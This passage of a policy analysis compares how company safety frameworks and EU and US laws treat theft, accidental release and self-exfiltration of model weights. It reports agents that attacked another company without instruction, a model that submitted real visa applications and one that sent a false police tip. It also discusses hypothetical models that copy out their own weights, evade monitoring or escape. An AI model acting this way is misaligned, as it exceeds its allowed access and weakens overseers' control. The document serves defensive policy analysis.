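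The critic's reading fits the text better. The footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy deals with partners separately, requiring Anthropic to document how models will meet the same standard in a partner's environment. If the policy excluded a partner's executives as insiders, that requirement would not cover some of the people most able to defeat the protection.

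The discussion then turned to the footnote's phrase "access to systems that process model weights", which many data-centre staff might have. Anthropic's second respondent had understood it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain the wording. That narrower reading excludes far fewer people. It no longer excludes an executive without authorisation, so Anthropic has to be able to stop that person.

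The participants did not settle the technical question of whether it could. Anthropic's respondent guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but was not confident. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of success. Nobody said how many partner staff had authorised access or gave the results of a physical attack on the machines that run Claude. The critic therefore had a good case that the policy was unclear, but did not prove that the weights were exposed.

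### Version 3: plans and recommendations

Anthropic's second respondent had promised to press for clearer wording in the next version. Instead, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it dropped the detailed list of attackers. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the July 2026 text keeps this structure. Anthropic explained that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards by itself, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible".

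| Type of model | Case that every developer should be able to make | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Theft would not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | The same for well-resourced groups, probably at about RAND's SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
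| Has wide access to sensitive systems and could plausibly commit serious sabotage | The model will not do so | Report on the model's abilities, inclinations and monitoring |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | The same for groups backed by leading states, for insiders with the most access, and for the model itself | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

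The answer to the first check now depends on which column of the policy is read. Leading states and a company's own chief executive appear as possible attackers only in the middle column, which lists recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Quoting that column as a promise misreads the policy. Anthropic does promise to delay development where necessary when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures.

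Anthropic's 2026 policy also dropped a firm rule on theft. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to delete a model's weights if even temporary measures could not protect them to the required standard.

The recommendations also have an exclusion, under which developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This could cover a cloud company that also develops AI, but only if such a regime existed.

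On the third check, Anthropic's policy now treats the model as a kind of insider. The company plans to use AI to search its development records for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Readers therefore have to work out from context whether "insiders" in the policy means people, models or both.

Self-exfiltration still has no separate entry. The entry on misaligned models covers sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. An escape by a hostile model might meet that description, but a model's copying its weights to an outside server to finish a job sooner probably would not. In practice, Anthropic's protection is somewhat broader than this wording. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists sandboxing and the security of model weights among the measures that block harmful actions by its own models.

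Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the public can see more evidence than before. Its policy requires outside review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that matters to the conclusion. Reviewers such as METR can test Anthropic's reasoning, but the policy does not require anyone to try to steal a model and publish the result. A separate yearly outside review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

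Anthropic's 2026 policy does not mention accidental release. It refers to theft and to "unauthorized access to or modification of models", but someone who publishes weights by mistake may be fully authorised to handle them. Some of the company's other practices help indirectly. For example, under the 2025 policy it tested models without their safety training, on the assumption that someone might steal them. The results are just as useful for judging how much harm an accidental release could do.

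### The other companies

The other companies' frameworks also change, so the comparison below gives the date of each version. Anyone relying on a 2025 version should repeat the four checks on the latest text.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets requirements for three abilities: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It addresses theft by requiring stronger security for a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them. Two other parts of the framework concern what a model might do on its own. OpenAI describes safeguards against a misaligned model separately from those against malicious users, and it lists autonomous replication as a research subject, without a threshold that would require particular protections. The framework predates the July 2026 incident and the monitoring and halting systems that followed, so it is a poor guide to how OpenAI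 now contains its agents.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 ties its recommended security to RAND's levels, so readers have to consult RAND's scale to see which attackers each level covers. A model protected at one level has no assurance against the attackers at higher levels. The company treats misalignment separately, through tests of whether a model could use reasoning to undermine human control, and proposes automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as an early safeguard. This is relevant to self-exfiltration, but a model could pass or fail the tests without anyone having checked whether it could reach its own weights.

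Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. If a model reached the framework's highest risk level, Meta would stop developing it, restrict access to it, and secure it against hacking and exfiltration. xAI's framework of August 2025 covers loss of control, mainly through tests of a model's honesty and similar traits. Its protection against theft is meant to stop a motivated non-state attacker, which implies no commitment to stop states. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 tracks advanced autonomy alongside weapons and hacking, and requires stronger security for the weights of more dangerous models.

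In the table, "partly" means the company addresses a related danger, such as sabotage or autonomy, but sets no specific requirement to stop a model from copying out its own weights. "Not listed" means the threat is not among the risks the framework covers. The ratings describe what each company wrote, and a company may do more in practice.

| Company and version | Theft | Accidental release | Self-exfiltration |
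|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Addressed | Not listed | Partly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Addressed | Not listed | Partly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Addressed | Not listed | Partly |
| Meta, February 2025 | Addressed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI, August 2025 | Addressed | Not listed | Partly |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Addressed | Not listed | Partly |

The gap in the middle column probably comes from how companies build these frameworks. They start with a dangerous ability, set a threshold for it and attach protections to the threshold. A mistaken upload is not an ability of the model, so no test of the model will reveal the risk. A company could fill the gap by requiring release checks for every closed model, whatever its abilities.

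## Reading laws and government reports

Laws mention accidental release almost as rarely as company frameworks do. New York's legislature included it in a 2025 law, then replaced the wording the following year. Even when a law lists incidents, a short condition attached to the list can exclude nearly everything on it. Assessing such a law depends on knowing which models it covers, whether an incident counts before anyone is hurt, and when and to whom the developer must report it.

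### The European texts

Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act mentions leaks and theft, but it isn't binding like the Act itself, because recitals explain a law and the duties are in its articles. In the European Commission's text of the recital, developers should consider accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and theft when they protect a model against "malicious use or attacks". The recital therefore treats an accidental leak as an opportunity for people who want to misuse the model, which is reasonable. It doesn't mention a model that copies itself out.

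Under a separate sentence in the recital, if the development or use of a model causes a serious incident, the developer should report it "without undue delay" to the Commission and national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A leak that has not yet caused such harm probably doesn't qualify, even though the recital lists leaks among the dangers.

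The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice uses "(self-)exfiltration" for both a person taking the weights and a model copying itself out. The code classes this as an insider threat and calls for sandboxes around models. Developers that follow the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including (self-)exfiltration of weights, to the AI Office within five days.

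Classifying a model as an insider encourages a developer to limit the model's access as it would an employee's. But some precautions against insiders, such as background checks, have no effect on a model, so a developer could take many precautions against "insider threats" while doing very little to prevent self-exfiltration. An assessor should ask separately about the sandboxes used to contain the model.

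Under the code, developers should also set up record-keeping before an incident happens, because the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice one. Without those records, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or a model started a transfer.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act has had two quite different definitions of a reportable incident. The 2025 version, in the New York State Senate's bill text, covered all three risks in one list: the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. An incident counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the harm itself did not have to happen. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The developer had 72 hours to tell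 the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to the legal database CounselStack.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that article and substituted a new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

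- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

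The definition no longer includes "inadvertent release" or "escape", and it covers theft only if somebody is physically hurt. California's SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, has an almost identical definition. Neither law defines "exfiltration" or "loss of control".

Injury is a poor test for whether a developer must report stolen weights. The most likely uses of a stolen model include fraud and hacking, which can do great damage without physically hurting anyone. If a thief did use the model to hurt someone, that might happen months later, and an investigator would have to connect the injury to that particular copy. By then a report would be too late to warn other developers about the method of theft. The argument for requiring an injury is that it keeps the number of reports small, and that a developer that has lost its weights already has good reason to call the police.

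Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be covered in the EU but not in New York or California, however capable it was. As training methods improve, models need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold excludes increasingly capable models.

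EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit on 17 November to enforce the state's law, and that large developers must register with an office in the Department of Financial Services by 1 January. A proposed second version of the law would add independent audits and could restrict developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

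The office may be able to fill some of the gaps without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows it to consider additional reporting requirements by rule. Lawyers would have to judge whether that power covers incidents outside the law's own definition, and a developer might well challenge a rule that included them.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, drops the injury condition. It would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any exfiltration of them or any loss of control as a critical safety incident. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Fines could reach $1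 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

The bill's rules for company frameworks cover cybersecurity for unreleased weights but do not specifically require companies to contain a running model. The draft is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's first notice about the Hugging Face attack. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add containment language because of that attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

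The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), covers theft and self-exfiltration in a single paragraph. It would give a developer seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about theft or attempted theft of weights, evidence that weights had been "exfiltrated or materially compromised", or behaviour suggesting that a model was itself trying to exfiltrate weights. Including attempts is useful because a failed attempt can reveal a model's inclination before any weights leave. The paragraph also covers transfers of "related model artifacts", which might include an agent's harness.

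The closing words of that paragraph, "outside of a testing environment", need clearer drafting because they could describe either where the weights go or where the model is when it tries to move them. On the second reading, a developer might not have to report an attempt that began in a test, as the July incident did. Another paragraph would probably still cover such an attempt. It requires developers to report models that evade oversight or obtain unauthorised access, unless the behaviour both came solely from a test designed to elicit it and does not indicate how the model would behave in use.

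The AI Incident Reporting bill sets no computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, so nobody can yet say whether it would apply to a particular company.

As of December 2026, neither FRONTIER nor the AI Incident Reporting bill appears to have become law, so both are still best treated as proposals. The AI Incident Reporting bill was introduced on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). FRONTIER, numbered H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none of those had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unpassed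 bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### Federal guidance on agents

The clearest official distinction between a model's actions and a person's is in voluntary guidance from October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Self-exfiltration would normally count as a control incident, but an agent following instructions that an outsider hid in a web page would not.

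Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. Hoefer's example of a control incident involved no hacking of the model and no movement of weights. A Claude model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

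The guidance is therefore useful for identifying uninstructed behaviour, but a count of control incidents would be a poor measure of how often weights leave. Under the guidance, developers are also asked to share near misses, meaning events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. A White House task force on advanced AI declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

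### Three invented events

Suppose a developer has a closed model that every one of these texts covers, and that both bills have passed as drafted. None of the following events injures anyone:

- **Theft:** a hacker uses a stolen password to copy the weights.
- **Accidental release:** an engineer puts the weights in a folder and makes it public by mistake, and two strangers download them.
- **Self-exfiltration:** an agent copies its own weights to a rented server so that a job will finish sooner. Nobody told it to, and it does not hide the transfer.

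| Text | Theft | Accidental release | Self-exfiltration | Deadline and recipient for reportable incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Without undue delay, to the Commission and national authorities |
| EU code (voluntary) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Five days, to the AI Office |
| New York, 2025 version (repealed) | If it raised the risk of critical harm | If it raised the risk of critical harm | If it raised the risk of critical harm | 72 hours, to the attorney general and homeland security division |
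| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | No | 72 hours, to the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| FRONTIER bill | Yes | Probably | Yes | 72 hours, to the Under Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | Yes | Probably | Yes | Seven days, to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Not a control incident | Not a control incident | Yes | Voluntary notice to NIST, NSA and CISA |

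None of the binding laws in the table that are in force or about to take effect clearly requires a report of any of the three events. A developer could lose its most valuable model to a hacker in January 2027 and have no duty under the New York or California incident rules to tell the state, as long as nobody was hurt. Other laws, such as those on stolen personal data or disclosure to investors, might still require notice.

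If the agent had disguised the transfer to get past its developer's monitoring, the New York and California provisions on deception might apply even if no one was injured. The developer would still have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that copied itself out openly would not be covered by these provisions, although its weights would be just as far out of the developer's control.

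#### The public folder

Accidental release is hard to classify because most of the texts describe something an intruder does. If a stranger obtains weights through a public link, "unauthorized access" is a natural description because the developer never meant to share them, but the developer could reply that it had mistakenly given everyone access. The FRONTIER bill doesn't settle which reading is right. The AI Incident Reporting bill's term "materially compromised" fits better because it doesn't depend on how the stranger got the weights.

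If nobody downloads the weights, the FRONTIER bill probably doesn't apply. The AI Incident Reporting bill might, because it has a paragraph on near misses. A developer would have to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and was prevented only by luck or something else unrelated to its own safeguards. If the developer's routine scan found the folder and closed it in time, no report would be due, because the safeguards worked. If the folder was public for a week and nobody happened to look, the developer would have to report it, provided the model was dangerous enough.

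The WizardLM-2 case fits even less well. Researchers published the model on purpose but without a required safety test, and the people who downloaded it had every reason to think they were allowed to. "Inadvertent release" might just cover this case, but "theft" and "exfiltration" clearly don't.

A legislature could close the gap by requiring a report whenever the weights of an unreleased model become available to anyone outside the developer without proper approval, whatever the cause. The developer would not have to establish that cause before reporting, which it may be unable to do in 72 hours. The report form could then include questions about who started the event and whether any human instructed a model to take part. The form in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved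 internal use of a model, but not who acted. The AI Incident Reporting Act would at least require reports to identify any known or suspected attacker and any failed safeguard.

#### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ, but they generally start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. Suppose a hacker copies the weights on 1 March and the developer first has good reason to believe this on 12 April. Reports would be due on 15 April under the FRONTIER bill, 17 April under the EU code and 19 April under the AI Incident Reporting bill. The six weeks taken to detect the theft matter much more than the four days between the earliest and latest deadlines.

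Hoefer describes an incident with a similar delay. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by two months, compared with days at most for a shorter reporting deadline.

Developers may also hesitate to write candid reports, because an account of which safeguards failed could help anyone who wants to sue them. The AI Incident Reporting bill would prevent a report from being used as evidence against the developer that submitted it. Governments also could not use the report to regulate that developer, except to enforce the reporting rules or respond to a danger. Independent evidence of the same events could still be used. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which keeps them from the press but does not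 give them the same protection in court.

### The exemption for weaker models

Under the EU code, a developer does not have to apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because the extra harm from a theft is only what the thief can do with the stolen model that they couldn't do with the best downloadable one. If the stolen model is worse at everything the thief cares about, the theft adds no harm.

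The same conclusion applies to accidental release, since people fear the same misuse. In both cases, it depends on comparing the abilities that matter for that misuse, because a closed model may be worse than an open one overall but better at finding software flaws.

The argument is less convincing for a misaligned model that acts on its own. The relevant comparison is between what happens if the model misbehaves and what happens if it doesn't, and a better open model on the internet changes neither outcome. The misaligned model may also be running inside the developer's network, unlike a downloaded one. A developer might keep thousands of agents running on last year's model long after an open model has surpassed it.

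The exemption is easier to defend for harm outside the company. Anyone can already set a stronger open model loose on the internet, so the escape of a weaker one adds little, and a weaker model is also less likely to escape. But this argument doesn't cover harm inside the company, where an agent can delete data or sabotage research without being the most capable model available. The agent may also have access that an outsider running a better model would need months to get.

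The exemption applies only to the code's security commitment, which includes the sandboxes. Developers must still assess the risk of loss of control and report serious incidents. A developer could therefore remove the sandbox around an older model but would still have to report the model's escape within five days. A better rule would exempt weaker models only from measures against theft and accidental release. It would keep sandboxes and monitoring in place for as long as a model ran as an agent with access to anything valuable.

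### How the *International AI Safety Report* divides the subject

The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues covers loss of control and the security of weights in separate parts, while the EU code puts them together. The report's chapter on loss of control is in the part on risks, as a kind of malfunction. Its chapter on open-weight models, which covers the security of weights, is in the part on managing risk.

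Both arrangements are defensible. Bengio and colleagues were surveying evidence, and the evidence on whether models would try to escape has little in common with the evidence on hackers. The code's drafters were listing precautions, and many precautions against theft also make it harder for a model to escape. But someone who reads only the report's open-weight chapter could easily conclude, wrongly, that protecting weights is only about preventing human misuse. Someone who reads only the loss-of-control chapter could miss that securing the weights also helps keep a model under control.

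The division also affects how people can fairly cite the report. Its finding that there had been no confirmed public theft of weights by December 2025 is evidence about theft, though weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. The finding doesn't directly address whether a model would try to leave. Officials can find the report's view of self-exfiltration under "autonomous replication" and "loss of control" as well as "weights". The report has no separate chapter on accidental release.

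## How merging the three distorts policy

When a policy argument treats theft, accidental release and self-exfiltration as one risk, evidence about one can be used to support a measure against another. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) warns that people who blur different kinds of rogue behaviour may overreact in some ways and be complacent in others. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), published a week after OpenAI's first notice about the Hugging Face attack, complained that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

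Each of the four arguments below is partly right. An assessor can find the mistake in each by writing out its premises and looking for the point where it switches from one threat to another.

### "Securing the weights keeps AI under control"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner called security "the first line of defense against uncontrolled or misaligned AI systems". Leike's 2023 post likewise described preventing self-exfiltration as a natural line of defence. It is easy to build a stronger argument on these remarks:

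1. A developer controls a model if it can shut the model down.
2. It can do that as long as the weights are only on its own servers.
3. Good security keeps the weights there.
4. Therefore good security keeps the model under control.

The threat changes between the third line and the fourth. Security keeps the weights from leaving, but the conclusion is about how the model behaves. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the weights of OpenAI's agents stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout the July incident, so somebody could have found the machines and shut them down. The think tank is more certain about this than the public evidence justifies. But if it is right, the incident is a clear counterexample, because the agents attacked another company without their weights leaving OpenAI.

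A developer also has to detect a problem before it can stop it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the agents' activity, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Better protection for the weights would not have helped that team understand what it saw.

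Leike expected developers to work hard to prevent self-exfiltration because they want to protect their intellectual property. That motive is strong for a new model that rivals would pay for but weak for last year's model, even if the company still uses the older model for its own work. A regulator who relies on this motive therefore assumes that the models worth stealing are also the ones that might misbehave.

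Confusing the three risks can also leave gaps in what a law covers. The think tank paper *Control Failure* argues that rules tied to "deployment" or "release" will not do enough about harm from models a company uses internally. A rule that accepted secure weights as proof of control would have a similar gap.

If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can still stop the model, which limits how long a failure can last. If the weights leave those servers, the loss is probably permanent, as Leike pointed out in his post. This justifies spending money to secure the weights, but the developer still needs monitoring to notice misbehaviour and limits on what agents can do in the meantime.

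### "Rivals will steal the models, so development should be secret or centralised"

Aschenbrenner mainly argues in his chapter that China could match years of American work by stealing a finished model, which is a file, and that a private company can't protect that file from a state that makes theft its top priority. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably still get the weights despite an all-out private effort. Reducing the chance to single digits would require "more or less, a government project". Staff would work in rooms built for classified material, and data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases.

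Aschenbrenner then connected theft with safety, arguing that a country one or two years ahead would have time to make its AI safe, but a country one or two months ahead would have to race. That is plausible, but preventing theft only provides the time. To use it well, the people inside the project have to be able to find out whether their model is misaligned, and strict secrecy makes that harder. Even a government project that kept out every foreign spy could have a misaligned model working inside it. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the proposal depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in models has weakened the case for assuming it will.

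The argument also has problems when applied to theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chain could bring Chinese sabotage or surveillance hardware into its own data centres, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. Nobody can test that directly, but Aschenbrenner's own reasoning gives it some support. He thought that American security only had to stay ahead of the effort China put into espionage, and that China was not yet making its most extreme effort. Announcing a national project might prompt China to make that effort.

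Aschenbrenner's answer to the cost of secrecy is better than his critics sometimes allow. An American lead that grows at 90 per cent of its possible speed, he argued, is worth more than one that rivals steal entirely. The comparison assumes that theft is certain without the extra security. If the chance of losing the whole lead is *p*, and perfect security would slow research by a fraction *s*, the security is worthwhile when

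1 − *s* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is greater than *s*. A 10 per cent slowdown is worth accepting if the chance of theft is above 10 per cent. A 50 per cent slowdown, which Brundage thinks no company could accept, requires a chance above 50 per cent. Since real security is imperfect, the chance of theft would have to be higher still.

Secrecy also protects research know-how, while guarded data centres protect model weights. Aschenbrenner considered know-how the more urgent worry in 2024. It leaks through conversation, so secrecy is the natural defence. Brundage thinks protecting most of it would cost too much, and points out that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Protecting weights is more practical because almost nobody needs to handle them directly.

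There is still a good case for government help in protecting a few models from states. A model that could automate AI research would come first, since a thief could use it to catch up and then keep advancing. Intelligence agencies could share warnings, and governments could help with vetting and physical protection, without taking over development or shutting out independent evaluators. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted favoured such measures. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, and partnerships between government and private developers sixth.

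### "Models try to escape, so open-weight release should be restricted"

Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter published soon after OpenAI's disclosure, connects escaping agents to open-weight models through legal liability, although it does not call for restrictions. When an agent does damage, the victim will want compensation. In the July incident, the victim could eventually identify OpenAI. If the next agent runs on an open-weight model hosted anonymously, the victim may be unable to find the operator and may blame the model's developer instead. Developers would then be less willing to publish their best models.

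This is a reasonable prediction about liability, but as a reason to restrict open-weight models, it confuses one threat with another. Both models involved in the July attack were closed, and one was not on sale, so a ban on open release would not have affected the attack. Self-exfiltration is also not a concern for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

Such a restriction might even have hampered the defence. According to the newsletter, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to respond to the attack, apparently after the safeguards on a closed American model got in the way. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, responded to the incident by urging the American government to make clear that it would not ban models with advanced hacking abilities, since defenders would otherwise turn to Chinese ones. In a letter that July,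 summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, more than 50 companies defended open weights, arguing that open models widen access and promote innovation and competition. Those benefits are real, but they don't show how much harm a particular model could do.

Human misuse is a better reason to restrict open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where developers can manage the risks, but argues that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor or respond to misuse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes release conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. Some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A regulator could adopt that approach without any evidence that models try to escape.

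Tests of a model's inclinations are still somewhat relevant to release. People who download a model may run it in a weak sandbox with no monitoring, and the developer can't recall it after discovering that it takes drastic action without instruction. A developer should therefore test for such behaviour before publishing the model. The risk is that users will lose control of their own copies, which is different from self-exfiltration.

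Escape and open release overlap in one scenario. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, suggests that a model could escape by putting its weights on the internet. If it was useful, people would pay to run it. Users would then supply the computing power, which would remove the hardest part of the last step in the chain described earlier. A law against deliberate open release would do little to stop this, since no developer would have decided to publish the weights. Egress limits would help, as would requiring hosting sites to check who is behind an upload.

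*AI models are escaping their cages*, an op-ed on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, uses the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to argue for a kill switch. A kill switch fits those incidents because the agents were running on their developers' systems, where it could have stopped them. It would not work on an open-weight model running on a computer the developer doesn't control.

### "Nobody has documented a theft, so security spending is excessive"

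Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025. Anyone who uses this to argue for a smaller security budget has to assume that a theft would have become known and that security spending prevents only theft.

The assumption about publicity fits accidental releases better than thefts, because accidental releases usually become known. Brundage points out that a hack that never becomes public could harm users and national security at no direct cost to the company. The developer's accounts would then understate the loss, which suggests it may be spending too little on security.

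The other assumption leaves out self-exfiltration. Someone who drops egress limits because no thieves have appeared also removes a protection against the model copying itself out. The limits may be the reason no thefts have been recorded.

The best-known objections to such spending are based on other arguments. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, compares weights with the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T tried to control from the 1970s. Universities received the code under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored, and by about 1995 a free alternative, Linux, had made the effort irrelevant. Muffett expects the same to happen with AI and thinks the companies that share the most will win.

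That may be good commercial advice. But a stolen copy of Unix could not find flaws in a hospital's software, and a thief with a new model could do serious damage well before free models matched it. Openness also does not reduce the risk from agents working inside a developer's own network.

Brundage's objection to overspending is more useful, partly because he also thinks strong security is possible. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which their owners routinely protect even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it. That gives a developer a rough upper limit on spending against thieves who only want the model's abilities, since once theft costs that much, a sensible thief would train a model instead. The limit falls as open-weight models catch up. It does not apply to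 self-exfiltration, because a model acting to preserve itself can't do so by training a different one.

The defensible complaint, then, is that developers spend some of their security money in the wrong places. A developer is probably wasting some of that money if it protects every old model against a foreign state, and probably spending too little if it protects its strongest unreleased model no better than its payroll data.

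### A budget example

Suppose a developer estimates its expected loss from each threat over the next year (the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do). The figures, in millions of dollars, are invented. Option A pays for staff vetting and hardware encryption. Option B pays for stronger sandboxes and better monitoring of agents. The two options cost the same, and the developer can afford only one.

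| Threat | Expected loss | Saved by A | Saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 60 | 30 (50%) | 6 (10%) |
| Accidental release | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Self-exfiltration | 30 | 3 (10%) | 18 (60%) |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 24 |

Option A is the better purchase. But if the developer has merged the threats into one line called "loss of weights: 100", a manager may misapply a supplier's truthful report that A halves the risk of theft. The manager may take 50 per cent off the whole line and expect to save 50, which overstates the saving by 16. If A cost 40, the merged estimate would justify buying it, and the developer would lose 6.

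If the two largest losses were swapped, so that theft was 30 and self-exfiltration was 60, option A would save 15 + 1 + 6 = 22 and B would save 3 + 0 + 36 = 39. The ranking reverses, although the total is still 100 and neither option has changed. A manager who looked only at the merged line would again expect A to save 50 and would buy the wrong option.

The ranking can also change without such a large swap. If theft stays at 60 and accidental release at 10, B becomes the better choice once the expected loss from self-exfiltration is above 50. The assessor in the earlier example could only put the chance that a model would be inclined to try it between 0.001 and 0.1. If a chance of 0.05 corresponds to a loss of 30, and the loss rises in proportion, that range gives losses from 0.6 to 60. The developer therefore can't be sure that A is better, and new evidence about the model's inclination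 could change what it should buy. Merging the lines would hide this uncertainty from whoever approves the budget.

Gekker and colleagues' experts also ranked areas differently by importance and by cost-effectiveness. They placed the study of how an AI system might attack its own infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important areas. A developer that funded only those ten would have missed it.

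### The case for treating the threats together

Separating the threats also has drawbacks. Access management and a register of copies help with more than one of them, so a developer that ran three separate programmes would duplicate some of the work. Staff also follow short rules better than long ones. "Nobody moves weights without a second approval" is easy to remember, whereas a rule that depends on who is moving the weights, and why, makes mistakes more likely.

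Early in an incident, nobody may know the cause. Hugging Face disclosed its breach and went to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, and according to Free Systems, OpenAI took ten days to say that the agents were its own. If Hugging Face had had to choose between a plan for human hackers and a plan for rogue models, it could easily have chosen the wrong one. It was better off with a single plan for closing the hole and replacing stolen passwords.

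Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, makes the most developed argument for grouping. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he proposes that companies treat both open and closed models as insider risks. He argues that a model need not be malicious to pose a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or be compromised. Companies have decades of practice in managing this risk with people by verifying identities, limiting access and recording what happens.

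Nadella proposes keeping the controls outside the model, so that it cannot change its own permissions. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, no model should check its own work, and every important action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. Nadella deliberately sets aside the question of whether the model is aligned.

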